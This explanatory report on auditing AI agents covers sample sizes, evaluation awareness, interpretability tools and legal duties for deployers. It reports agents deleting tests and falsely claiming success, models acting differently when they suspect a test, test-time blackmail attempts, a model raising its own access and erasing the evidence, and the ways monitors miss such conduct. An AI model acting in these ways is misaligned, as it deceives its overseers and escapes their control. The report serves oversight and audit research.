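| On time | 864 of 960 granted (90%) | 720 of 800 granted (90%) |
| Late | 72 of 240 granted (30%) | 120 of 400 granted (30%) |

On these figures, the agent treated similar requests alike regardless of region, and the south had more late ones. The company may still want to know why southern customers apply late. Perhaps the post takes longer there. A neutral rule with unequal effects may also be unlawful, depending on discrimination law.

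If the difference had remained among requests that arrived on time, the auditor could have changed only the address on stored requests and rerun them. The auditor needs both tests because changing the address can miss the effect of other details that correlate with it. For example, the agent might penalise a phrase common in southern customers' messages, and changing the address would leave that phrase in place.

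Companies often do not record characteristics such as ethnicity, and guessing them from names introduces errors. A serious difference could also easily go unnoticed in small groups. With 30 customers in each group and the same refund rates, the margin of error would be about 22 points.

### How many clean cases are enough

Auditors often want to conclude that an agent breaks a rule rarely or never. If the true violation rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance that n cases are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for n gives the number of clean cases needed to rule out a rate of p or higher with 95% confidence:

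n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For a rate of 1%, this is 298.1, which rounds up to 299.

| Violation rate to rule out | Clean cases needed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

To rule out a given violation rate with 95% confidence, an auditor needs about 3 divided by that rate in test cases, all without violations. For a 1% rate, the exact number is 299, because an agent with that rate would produce 299 clean cases in a row less than 5% of the time. If the auditor finds one violation, ruling out a 1% rate requires 473 cases in total.

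The formula assumes that the auditor recognises every violation. If a monitor misses 51% of them, as in AISI's test with the full reasoning, a true violation rate of 1% would appear to be 0.49%. The auditor would then need 610 apparently clean cases to rule out the true rate of 1%.

A company that makes 50,000 payments a year could find no violation in a sample of 2,995 and still have close to 50 improper payments. This may be tolerable if each costs €20, but not if one sends €2 million to a fraudster. To rule out a one-in-100,000 event, the auditor would need about 300,000 clean cases. For rare but costly actions, it is usually better to remove the agent's permission or require a person's approval. The company can also search deliberately for failures. According to Infobae, OpenAI gives auditing agents large amounts of computing power for this purpose, and they have found models using other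 people's credentials and fabricating records. Such a search can show that a failure is possible, but not how often it happens in ordinary work.

**Cases that are not independent.** Suppose 299 invoices come from ten suppliers, and the agent handles every invoice from a supplier in the same way. The auditor effectively has only ten cases, which can rule out only violation rates above about 26%. Long tasks cause a related problem. *Position* (2026), a paper on the limits of behavioural tests, gives the compounding of problems over long tasks as one reason such tests are insufficient for agents. If an agent errs in 0.1% of steps, about 5% of its 50-step tasks contain an error. To draw conclusions about whole tasks, an auditor therefore has to sample whole tasks.

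Clean cases count only for the model version and prompt that produced them. If the vendor changes the prompt after 2,000 clean cases, the auditor cannot add 995 more and claim to have ruled out a failure rate of 0.1% for the new version. Replaying old cases helps to find differences, but the new version needs its own sample. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more during one model's deployment than between one model and the next, although updates to the standing instructions may explain some of this. A sample from one week in March is therefore weak evidence about the rest of the year, even if the model stays the same.

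### When the agent suspects a test

All these calculations assume that the agent behaves the same way in tests as in real work. This is doubtful because models can recognise or suspect that they are being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. According to Infobae, OpenAI says that more powerful models more easily notice inconsistent tool results, artificial data and obstacles that seem designed to provoke a certain behaviour. A test that uses a supplier with no history and an obviously suspicious invoice has some of these features.

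Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared the behaviour of six OpenAI models in a test of whether agents respect warnings with their behaviour in similar situations in anonymised records from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. According to Infobae, the models wrote that they suspected an evaluation in 57.0% to 83.7% of test attempts, depending on the model, and in 4.6% to 23.5% of real Codex episodes.

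All six models did worse when they suspected a test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Their guess about what the test measured seems to have mattered more than the suspicion itself. They succeeded in 61.3% of attempts when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but in only 22.8% when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions. This is plausible, because a model that mistakes a real warning for a planted trick has a reason to ignore it.

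Hsu and Arnesen then effectively ran a changed-input test. Telling the models that they were being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling them the correct objective and telling them an incorrect one moved their success rates substantially in opposite directions, which is good evidence that the perceived objective affects behaviour. The comparison with real work is less certain, because the test cases only approximately matched the Codex episodes and the study covered only six models.

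In contrast, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 generally behaved "unusually well" after recognising a test, according to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*. *V³AST-Bench* (2026), a safety test for coding agents, notes that an agent may take more risks to finish the task if it thinks its performance is being tested, but may refuse harmless work if it suspects a safety test. An auditor therefore cannot correct test results by making the same adjustment to every score.

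The effect can also change between model versions. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a coding task that tempted models to cheat, saying the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With the line, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 7% of runs instead of 34%. For Fable 5.1, the rate only fell from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work very tentative, and the line both announces a test and hints at what it measures. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that findings about one version hold for its successor.

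A model's written suspicion that it is being tested is an imperfect measure. As Exame points out, it does not prove that the model deliberately hid anything. A model can also recognise a test without writing so. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic accepts in its 2026 risk report that its models may do this more consistently than researchers believe. Providers also do not always publish what an auditor would most need. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that Anthropic reported evaluation awareness in 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5, but gave little indication of how it changed the model's behaviour.

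Suppose a supplier-approval agent passes all 299 test cases but writes in 60% of them that it suspects a test. All 299 cases would be enough to rule out a violation rate of 1%. If the auditor relies only on the other 40%, about 120 cases remain, enough to rule out a rate of 2.5%. Even this is optimistic, since the agent may have suspected a test in some of the 120 without writing it down.

### Sampling live work

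Examining what the agent does in its real job is a partial remedy. Live cases contain fewer signs of a test and come from the population the auditor cares about. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists monitoring during deployment alongside fixed tests and adversarial audits. Replaying live cases has some of the same advantages. Williams and colleagues found that models suspected a test about as often in their replayed conversations as in real traffic, and much less often than in traditional tests.

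*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) reports an audit of this kind by the research organisation Transluce. It covered 8,600 real coding sessions, some from a public data set called SWE-chat and some from Transluce's own use of coding agents. The researchers looked for two kinds of misconduct, overselling success and evading monitoring, and found severe cases of each in around 2% of sessions. Agents added code to a project's main version without authorisation, falsely claimed that reviewing agents had approved their work, and disabled tests after reasoning that they should not.

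In one session, an agent had to update a set of tests. It could not convert one of them, so it deleted that test and then reported "Integration Tests Converted ✅". Its reasoning mentioned the deletion, but an auditor could have found it without the reasoning by comparing the files before and after the session. The reasoning does show that the agent noted the deletion before reporting success, which makes an honest oversight less likely.

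With 8,600 sessions, chance adds only about 0.3 percentage points of uncertainty to a rate of 2%. The larger uncertainties are where to draw the line between severe and minor cases and whether these coding sessions resemble another company's. Auditors should not apply the rate to an invoice agent. But a modest audit can find problems this common, since a random sample of 149 sessions has a 95% chance of including at least one if the rate is 2%.

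Live sampling does not eliminate evaluation awareness. The models in the Codex episodes sometimes suspected a test during real work. Live sampling also finds violations only after they have happened, and only in situations that have already come up. To learn how the invoice agent would handle a new type of fraud, the auditor still has to construct a case. The best starting point is a real invoice with its full history and stored tool results, changed as little as the test allows.

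## Examining the model's internal computation

Repeated runs can show that mentioning the finance director makes an agent more likely to approve a supplier, but not whether the mention caused a particular approval. Examining the model's internal computation might show this, because that computation produced the decision, whatever the agent wrote about it. Interpretability research tries to make this computation understandable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra stresses the need for auditing techniques that go beyond the chain of thought.

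At each layer, a model represents every word fragment as a list of numbers, called an activation. A model with 60 layers and 4,096 numbers in each list computes about 246,000 numbers per fragment. The model's weights stay the same from one payment to the next, but its activations depend on the text, so anything that influences one payment in particular has to act through the activations.

Nobody has to save the activations when the agent acts, because anyone with the weights can recompute them later by running the stored text through the same version of the model, apart from small rounding differences. The text has to be complete, as it does for a rerun of the task, but here it must also include the hidden chain of thought.

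### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that uses a model's activations to predict whether some property is present. To test whether the invoice agent registers signs of deception in a supplier's e-mail, researchers would collect its activations on honest and deceptive e-mails and find the coefficients that best separate the two groups. Probes for deception by the model itself work the same way.

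In a toy example, an activation has only two numbers, 3 and 1, and a probe has coefficients 2 and −1. The score is 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5. If the threshold is 4, the probe flags deception.

A probe can be accurate for the wrong reason. If most of the deceptive e-mails in its training data mentioned money, it may have learned to detect mentions of money, and would then flag honest invoices too. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), recommends training the same kind of probe on random labels as well. If the probes score 90% on the real labels and 85% on the random ones, the 90% is weak evidence that the activation encodes the property.

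Even an accurate probe shows only that the information is there, not that the model uses it. To test that, researchers change the activation and let the model continue. One method removes the part to which the probe responds:

new activation = h − (h · w / |w|²) × w

Here h is the activation, w is the list of coefficients, h · w is the score and |w|² is the sum of the squared coefficients. In the toy example, h · w / |w|² is 5 / 5 = 1, so the new activation is (3, 1) − (2, −1) = (1, 2), and its score is 0.

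Suppose the agent refused to pay a supplier and the probe indicated deception in that supplier's e-mail. If the agent pays after the auditor removes the information about deception, that information probably contributed to the refusal. However, the removal may also damage other information, which could explain the change. If the agent still refuses, the information may still have contributed, because the model may hold a second copy elsewhere.

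Researchers can also do the reverse and copy that part of the activation into a run with an ordinary e-mail. If the agent now refuses, the copied information is enough to cause a refusal in that case.

Barez and colleagues consider probes useful for finding leads to test, but advise against judging a model's safety from probe results alone.

### Features

Unlike a probe, which finds only the property its builders chose, a sparse autoencoder can find concepts nobody thought to look for. It rewrites an activation as a combination of a few patterns, called features, from a large dictionary it has learned. For the supplier's e-mail, a hypothetical output is "bank details 4.1, urgent requests 2.7, polite closings 0.6".

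Training rewards the autoencoder for rebuilding the activation from few features, not for finding features that people can understand. After training, a person or another model names each feature by looking at the texts in which it is strongest. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) points out that a name may describe only something that usually accompanies what the feature responds to. For example, a feature named "urgent requests" might respond to exclamation marks, and would then miss an urgent request written without them.

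An experiment with Claude Haiku 3.5 is an example of a good causal test. Researchers asked the model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and a Texas feature became active before the model answered "Austin". When they suppressed that feature and put a California feature in its place, the model answered "Sacramento". If the Texas feature had merely accompanied the answer, the swap should not have produced the capital of California.

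This test took a lot of human work for one question. The features also came from a substitute model trained to imitate Claude, so they may not exactly match Claude's own components, although Claude itself produced "Sacramento". An auditor who wants to monitor features continuously must also choose which of the millions to watch. An alarm on fraud-related features would keep going off for an invoice agent whose job includes looking for fraud.

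### Translating activations into words

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable representations form a global workspace in language models*, which introduces the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. For each layer, they measured how small changes in an activation affect what the model later writes, and averaged these effects over many texts. The lens applies these averages to a new activation and lists the words that activation makes the model more likely to use.

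The words listed by the Jacobian lens need not appear in the text the model reads. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) gives an example in which the open model Qwen3.6-27B read about the thud of a boot connecting with a sphere. The lens ranked "football" first, at 54%, and "soccer" second, at 23%.

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the model uses these internal patterns. According to The Decoder's *Claude's hidden inner monologue is now readable*, replacing the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed Claude's answer about the number of legs from 8 to 6. Replacing "France" with "China" changed its answers about the capital, language, continent and currency. These changes are good evidence that the patterns help cause the answers.

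Clubic's *Claude a développé en silence une structure que les neuroscientifiques connaissent bien* (2026) reports that researchers suppressed all the patterns the lens displays and gave Claude 14 tasks. Claude could still do simple classification and factual recall, but its multi-step reasoning, analogies, translation and creative writing fell below the level of the much smaller Haiku model. Routine processing evidently does not depend on these patterns. If comparing €9,800 with a limit of €10,000 is routine for a model, the lens may show as little about the comparison as the chain of thought does.

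The lens has already helped researchers examine safety tests. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 read e-mails that gave it a chance to blackmail a supervisor. Words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lens before the model had written anything. When the researchers disabled those patterns, the model attempted blackmail in some runs, so its good conduct had depended partly on recognising the test. Clubic also mentions a model that recognised hidden instructions in its input without reporting them. An auditor would like to know whether an invoice agent did the same after opening a fraudster's e-mail.

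Barez and colleagues describe two limits of the lens. Each entry in its lists is a single word fragment, so "photo" could refer to photography or be the start of "photoperiodism". The lens also works best in the middle layers, roughly 38% to 92% of the way through Claude Sonnet 4.5. Earlier layers give noisy lists, and later ones mostly show what the model is about to write.

Other methods produce whole sentences. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about an activation, such as whether the audited model believes it is being tested. A natural-language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two models. One describes an activation in English, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards both models when the rebuilt activation is close to the original. For three Claude models, the rebuilt activations captured about 60% to 80%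 of the variation in the originals.

Šekrst and Geld object that a description can identify an activation without explaining what it does, much as a number plate identifies a car without explaining why it was speeding. Researchers can test a description by editing it. In one experiment, an NLA's description indicated that Claude planned to end a line of verse with "rabbit". The researchers changed this to "mouse", converted both descriptions back into activations, and added the difference to Claude's activation. Claude then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time. Without such a test, an NLA description is not much better supported than a sentence from the chain of thought.

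NLAs also produce many false claims. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced the number by briefly rewarding claims that a judge could confirm from the text. This works for a claim such as "the e-mail mentions a deadline", but auditors need claims such as "the model intends to hide the payment", which nobody can confirm by rereading the e-mail.

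### Auditing games

Researchers test whether such methods help an investigation by planting a behaviour in a model and seeing whether investigators can find it. In a 2025 game organised by Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, four teams examined a model with a hidden objective of getting high scores by exploiting flaws in its grading. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three teams found the objective. It also cites a game about deliberate underperformance, in which auditors with black-box access (the ability to send inputs and read outputs) could not identify the underperforming models.

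Human teams can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used Claude Haiku 4.5 as the investigator. They planted 14 behaviours, such as inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, in versions of Llama 3.3 70B. They combined two ways of planting each behaviour with two ways of training the model not to confess it, which gave 56 models. The investigator could chat with a model and use one additional tool. It then submitted ten guesses and succeeded if any was right.

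| Additional tool | Uses the model's internals? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None, only chat | No | 35.5% |
| A helper model writes many texts for the target to continue | No | 58.0% |
| A helper model has the target write the user's side of conversations | No | 53.2% |
| A helper model chooses the target's opening words | No | 51.6% |
| Summaries of 50 automated test conversations | No | 30.9% |
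| Pushing activations towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

No tool that used a model's internals did as well as the best black-box tools. The five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on models with the stronger training against confession.

Part of the problem was how the investigator used its tools. Models pushed towards honesty often falsely admitted to misconduct, and the investigator followed these false leads. One planted behaviour was faking solutions to impossible programming problems by writing in the expected test answers. The sparse autoencoder showed features related to programming problems, but the investigator kept asking generic questions and missed the behaviour. Features did help it detect a bias against AI regulation, in 8 of 16 runs instead of 1, but it detected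 the bias in 15 runs when a helper model chose the opening words.

Internal evidence may still be useful despite these results. Haiku 4.5 is not among Anthropic's strongest models, and Sheshadri and colleagues think better investigators may make better use of the tools. But they also warn that deliberately planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that arise on their own. A success rate of 58% with ten guesses is far below what an auditor would call reasonable assurance.

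An investigator may also find nothing because the model rarely shows the planted behaviour. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a check of 13 AuditBench models against an untrained Qwen model. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour in more than half of its responses to prompts designed to trigger it, and clearly more often than the untrained model did. Only 7 passed. Anyone who quotes a success rate from an auditing game should first check that the planted behaviour occurs.

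### Explaining a single decision

An investigator has many chances to notice a planted bias because it affects many responses. A disputed payment is a single event, and recent tests on single cases are less encouraging.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, looked for unexpected behaviour in responses to real user prompts, then changed the prompts to find the cause. For example, when asked to explain a small function, randomNum(max, min), the open model Gemma-3-27B gave the wrong range of results in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made this error in only 1 of 30, so the original names had evidently caused it.

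The researchers then asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict which changes to a prompt would alter a behaviour. It used either the transcript alone or the transcript plus an activation oracle, an NLA or a sparse autoencoder. None of the tools improved its predictions for either of the two target models. The tools did not improve predictions by GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro either.

The tools' output usually included both the cause and the behaviour, but not the connection between them. Among the changes that altered the behaviour, the causal link was explicit in the NLA's output in only 0.6% of cases. An auditor might therefore learn that the agent had registered an urgent e-mail without learning that the e-mail was why it paid.

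Karvonen and colleagues did not let the predictor change activations, because that would have been close to running the experiment it was meant to predict. Their result is therefore evidence against the usefulness of reading activations, but not of causal tests. However, a full investigation by changing prompts cost only about $1 to $2, and a deployer can do that without access to the model's internals. It makes sense to start by changing prompts and to look inside the model only if the question remains open.

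Bazzani and Mossing ran a test that resembles a dispute over what caused one decision. They gave Qwen3-8B 30 questions with a black square beside the right answer, then a final question with the square beside a wrong one. When the model got the final question wrong, a judge read the NLA's description and decided whether the square had caused the error. The researchers knew the answer because they had also run the final question without the misleading square. Changes that improved the NLA on most other tests did not help on this one. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done if the input had been different.

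The methods have also had trouble with evaluation awareness, although the blackmail test seemed promising. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by the UK's AI Security Institute. When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of tests as tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%, yet the share of cases in which the model mentioned a test unprompted fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. An auditor who counted only unprompted mentions would have wrongly concluded that the newer model was less aware of being tested.

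Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B to put the sign § in its answer whenever it recognised a test, without mentioning the test in its reasoning. The researchers could then use the sign to identify the cases the model had recognised. They tried ten probes, 22 ways of scoring the J-lens and several activation oracles, none of which detected the recognition reliably.

The sign is an imperfect label. It appeared in 99.7% of answers to one multiple-choice test but in only 5% of responses to a set of harmful requests, so it may mostly track whether a question looks like an exam. The researchers also built their tools on the original model instead of the retrained one. Still, the cues were obvious enough that a dependable method should have done better. If "fake" or "test" doesn't appear in a J-lens list, an auditor can't take that as evidence that the agent believed a case was real.

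An incident at Anthropic bears more directly on why an agent took a particular action. According to Bazzani and Mossing, an early version of the model Claude Mythos Preview found a way to give itself greater access rights, then removed the evidence. NLA descriptions of its activations characterised the removal as an attempt to avoid detection. During the training of Claude Opus 4.8, researchers also used NLAs to find cases where the model seemed to be reasoning about a grader mentioned in neither the prompt nor its answer.

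In both cases, the developer was examining its own model and had full access to it. For Mythos Preview, the actions alone showed that evidence had disappeared, and the NLA output indicated a likely motive. According to Šekrst and Geld, Anthropic says it reads NLA output for themes rather than single claims and checks findings by independent methods before fully trusting them. An auditor should take at least the same precautions before naming a motive for an agent's payment.

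### A detector for unfaithful reasoning

If an auditor cannot find the true reason for a decision, it would still help to know that the written one is unreliable. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, built a detector called VERITAS for this purpose. It works in four steps:

1. A small open model reads the question and the chain of thought, and the software records its activations at the ends of sentences and clauses.
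2. The software measures how closely these activations match the J-lens patterns for particular words, in each layer and in each fifth of the text.
3. The words are ones that earlier comparisons of faithful and unfaithful reasoning on the same questions linked to faithful reasoning, such as "provided" and "assess".
4. A simple classifier uses the strength of the matches, and how they change through the text, to label the chain of thought as faithful or unfaithful.

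The researchers report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the detector's accuracy on faithful texts and its accuracy on unfaithful texts. In BonaFide, one of the data sets, 87.5% of the texts are unfaithful. A program that called every text unfaithful would have 87.5% ordinary accuracy but 50% balanced accuracy, the same as guessing.

| Data set | VERITAS with Qwen3-4B | VERITAS with Llama-3.1-8B | Judge that reads only the text (Qwen / Llama) |
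|---|---|---|---|
| BonaFide (misleading hints) | 85.2% | 88.4% | 58.1% / 42.5% |
| AQuA (algebra) | 76.5% | 72.0% | 67.3% / 53.6% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 71.9% | 68.8% | 60.6% / 59.1% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 76.8% | 77.3% | 57.1% / 47.8% |
| HLE-Bio (biomedicine) | 64.1% | 62.1% | 44.4% / 47.9% |

VERITAS averaged about 74%, roughly nine points above the best competing method for each model. The judges were small models with seven or eight billion parameters, so a stronger judge might reduce the gap.

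The main weakness is in the first step. Other models wrote most of the chains of thought, so VERITAS usually examined the activations of a substitute model reading text that it had not written. It could not observe what the original model had computed but left out of the text. BonaFide counts a text as unfaithful if it follows a hint without acknowledging it, so VERITAS may partly have learned to recognize how such texts are written. That could be useful, but it is closer to analyzing the text than to inspecting the computation that produced it.

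This weakness has a practical advantage, because a deployer can run such a detector on its own computers even when the agent's model is closed. However, the detector needs the full chain of thought, which many providers withhold, and Wang and colleagues did not test it on summaries. When they applied a trained detector to a different data set, it kept 88% to 90% of its usual score, but all the data sets consist of questions and answers, not business tasks.

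As with other monitors, many of VERITAS's flags would be false alarms. If it correctly labelled 75% of faithful chains of thought and 75% of unfaithful ones, and 200 of an agent's 1,000 chains of thought were unfaithful, it would flag 350, of which only 150 would be unfaithful. An auditor could use the flags to choose cases for reruns, but not to reject an agent's explanation.

### Access to closed models

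Providers of closed models do not share the weights and activations, so deployers cannot use most of these methods themselves. Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. Barez and colleagues largely adopt their arguments and emphasise two. The first is that a black-box test can show that a safeguard failed, but not which part of the model was responsible or how to repair it. The second is that developers have less reason to find out how failures arise if audits rely only on such tests.

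For example, a deployer may discover that the invoice agent skips an approval when it receives an e-mail threatening legal action. If the provider trains the model to resist that wording, the underlying weakness could remain. Someone who had found the part of the model that causes the behavior could test whether other kinds of pressure affect it too.

AuditBench somewhat weakens the case for internal access, because its best tools did not use activations. But those tools had the target model continue raw text or start its answer with chosen words, and a provider's ordinary interface may not allow either. An auditor may therefore need more access than a customer has, even without looking inside the model. The causal tests on activations still require internal access.

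Providers have serious reasons to refuse access to a model's internals. Anyone who obtains the weights can copy the model, and even partial access might help a competitor imitate it. Barez and colleagues also warn that the techniques for correcting a model's knowledge could let someone insert false information undetected. These are good reasons not to send the weights to every customer, but they are weaker reasons to refuse an auditor who works under supervision on the provider's computers and takes away only the results. METR's investigators worked at OpenAI on similar terms, although they examined transcripts rather than activations.

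A less intrusive option is for the auditor to specify the tests and the provider to run them. The auditor could include cases with known answers, such as a payment whose cause the deployer has already established by changing the inputs. If the provider's method gives the wrong answer in those cases, its result for the disputed payment deserves little weight.

The provider could also attest that it examined the model and found no sign of deception. Given the results of Donnelly and colleagues, a statement that the provider's probes found nothing is not sufficient. An auditor would have to ask which method the provider used, on which version of the model, and how often that method misses a known problem.

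A deployer that runs an open-weight model can do all of this itself or hire someone to do it. A deployer that uses a closed model should ask for a contract that requires the provider to keep the exact model version and the full text of disputed cases, because nobody can recompute the activations without both.

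## What laws and supervisors require a company to explain

A deployer whose provider refuses access to the model's internals still has legal duties. Companies often treat these as one general duty to "explain the AI", but there are three, and each needs different evidence:

| Duty | Who can demand it | What the company has to show | Suitable evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep records | Supervisors and auditors | What happened and who authorised it | Action logs, approvals, bank statements |
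| Oversee and control | Supervisors and the company's own board | That people can notice a failure and stop it | Named reviewers, test results, past interventions |
| Give reasons | The person affected | Why the decision went against that person | A rule that determined the decision |

A company that confuses the duty to keep records with the duty to give reasons may pay for reasoning text that no record-keeping rule requires, or send a rejected customer a log extract when the law entitles the customer to a reason.

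### Records of what happened

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists the uses that count as high-risk. They include hiring and credit scoring, according to Secure Privacy, a compliance-software vendor.

The European Commission's *Article 12* page says high-risk systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime. The logs have to help people identify risks and monitor the system in use. The article does not mention reasons. It lists specific fields, such as the database searched and the people who verified a match, only for remote biometric identification. The provider of a credit agent has to work out for itself which fields are necessary, so its log might comply with Article 12 and still lack the time of an approval.

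Deployers must keep these logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for "at least six months", according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. Six months is too short for many audits, because a log entry from January could be gone before an auditor examines the year's decisions. The duty covers only logs under the deployer's control. If the vendor holds them, the deployer needs a contract that entitles it to a copy.

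An agent that pays suppliers does not normally fall under Annex III, but financial law applies to its payments. The US Securities Exchange Act requires listed companies to keep books that "in reasonable detail, accurately and fairly reflect the transactions". These companies must also have controls that give reasonable assurance that transactions follow management's authorisation. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires management to assess its controls over financial reporting every year, and the chief executive and chief financial officer must personally certify the company's reports.

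For the €9,800 payment, the company therefore has to show that someone authorised the agent to make such payments, that this one stayed within the limits, and that the ledger records it correctly. It can show all of this without knowing the agent's reasons. If the money went to a fraudster, the company also has to look at its own procedures and ask why no control caught the changed bank details.

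### Oversight and control

The European Commission's *Article 14* page covers human oversight of high-risk systems. The provider must enable the people overseeing a system "to properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" of it, to notice when it behaves abnormally, and to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The article also covers interpreting an output correctly, overriding it and stopping the system.

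Most of this concerns how the system behaves in general. A loan officer who knows that an agent misreads one payslip in 50 understands one of its limitations, even if nobody can explain why it misread a particular payslip. Test results are therefore better evidence of this kind of understanding than a large archive of chains of thought.

The deployer must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority". IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that companies often offer an organisation chart as proof. It lists better evidence: a named reviewer, their authority to decide, the events that trigger an intervention, how problems are escalated, and a record of what happened when the system behaved abnormally. An auditor can pick several abnormal events from the action log and check whether the reviewer responded.

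Article 26 also requires deployers to suspend a high-risk system, and to inform the provider or distributor and the authorities, if they have reason to think that using it as instructed may present a risk of the kind the Act defines. This duty applies even if the deployer does not yet know the cause, so an unfinished investigation is not a good reason to keep the agent running.

Chris Painter, METR's president, told a US Senate hearing that the speed and volume of agents' work often make detailed human supervision impossible (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*). Article 14 calls for "appropriate and proportionate" measures, which seems to allow people to supervise a monitor and read samples of the agents' work. To do this, they need to know how often the monitor misses problems.

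US bank supervisors have dealt with opaque models since at least 2011, when the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency published guidance known as SR 11-7. It described three checks on a model: whether its design is sound, whether it keeps working in use, and whether its outputs match real outcomes. Under the guidance, if a vendor withholds details of its model, a bank may have to rely more on testing how the outputs change with the inputs and on comparing the model with others. Both methods also work for agents. A bank should confirm which guidance its supervisor now applies, and whether it covers AI agents, before basing a programme on the 2011 text.

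Guideline E-23, from Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), covers model risk at banks and insurers, including risk from AI, and takes effect on 1 May 2027. It is mainly about managing models, which means keeping an inventory, rating each model's risk, and controlling each model from development to retirement. A bank can do much of this for an agent without knowing the reason for any one decision. In July 2026, Friesen (2026) wrote in *Your AI made a decision, and Canadian regulators want to know how* that Canadian banks and insurers had less than a year to prove to regulators how their AI makes decisions. That description could easily mislead a bank into thinking it must explain every output.

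In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority launched the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, a voluntary framework specifically for agents. The framework has four parts: limiting risks in advance, making people meaningfully accountable, adding technical controls, and helping users act responsibly. It recommends human approval at important points, such as before an irreversible action. For the invoice agent, the first payment to a new bank account would be an obvious point to require approval.

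### When the EU duties begin

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed most of the EU's duties for high-risk AI. The sections that contain Articles 12, 14 and 26 apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The EU attributes the delay mainly to late technical standards and late national arrangements for assessing systems.

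The Act will apply to most high-risk systems already in use on the relevant date only after "significant changes in their designs". A lender that starts using a credit agent in November 2027 could avoid the new duties for some time. Changing an agent's underlying model might well count, in which case few agents would stay exempt for long. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

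The Omnibus also gives new powers to the AI Office, the European Commission's supervisor for some AI systems. The office can order operators it supervises to provide "access to, and explanations relating to, their AI systems" and to retain documents. Operators that respond with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information risk a fine. A company that presents a model's own account of its behaviour as an established explanation would run that risk, because such accounts often leave out factors that affected the behaviour.

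### Reasons owed to the person affected

A duty to give reasons is much harder to meet with an opaque agent. The leading European decision is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22), from February 2025. A mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found the customer not creditworthy enough. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people in this position a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

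The EU Court of Justice held that the customer could demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the personal data. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, so neither a mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result. A company that claims the information is a trade secret has to give it to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

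The words "actually applied" matter most for agents, because a plausible reason that played no part in the decision does not meet this standard, however clearly the agent writes it. The Court's suggestion resembles a changed-input test, so a company may be able to produce a useful explanation without examining the model's internals.

This GDPR right applies to decisions based solely on automated processing. A company cannot necessarily avoid it by having a person sign off on the decision. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency Schufa, the Court held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on the score.

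Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation of decisions that a deployer takes "on the basis of the output" of most Annex III systems, so it can also apply when a person made the final decision. The European Commission's *Article 86* page says that the affected person can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

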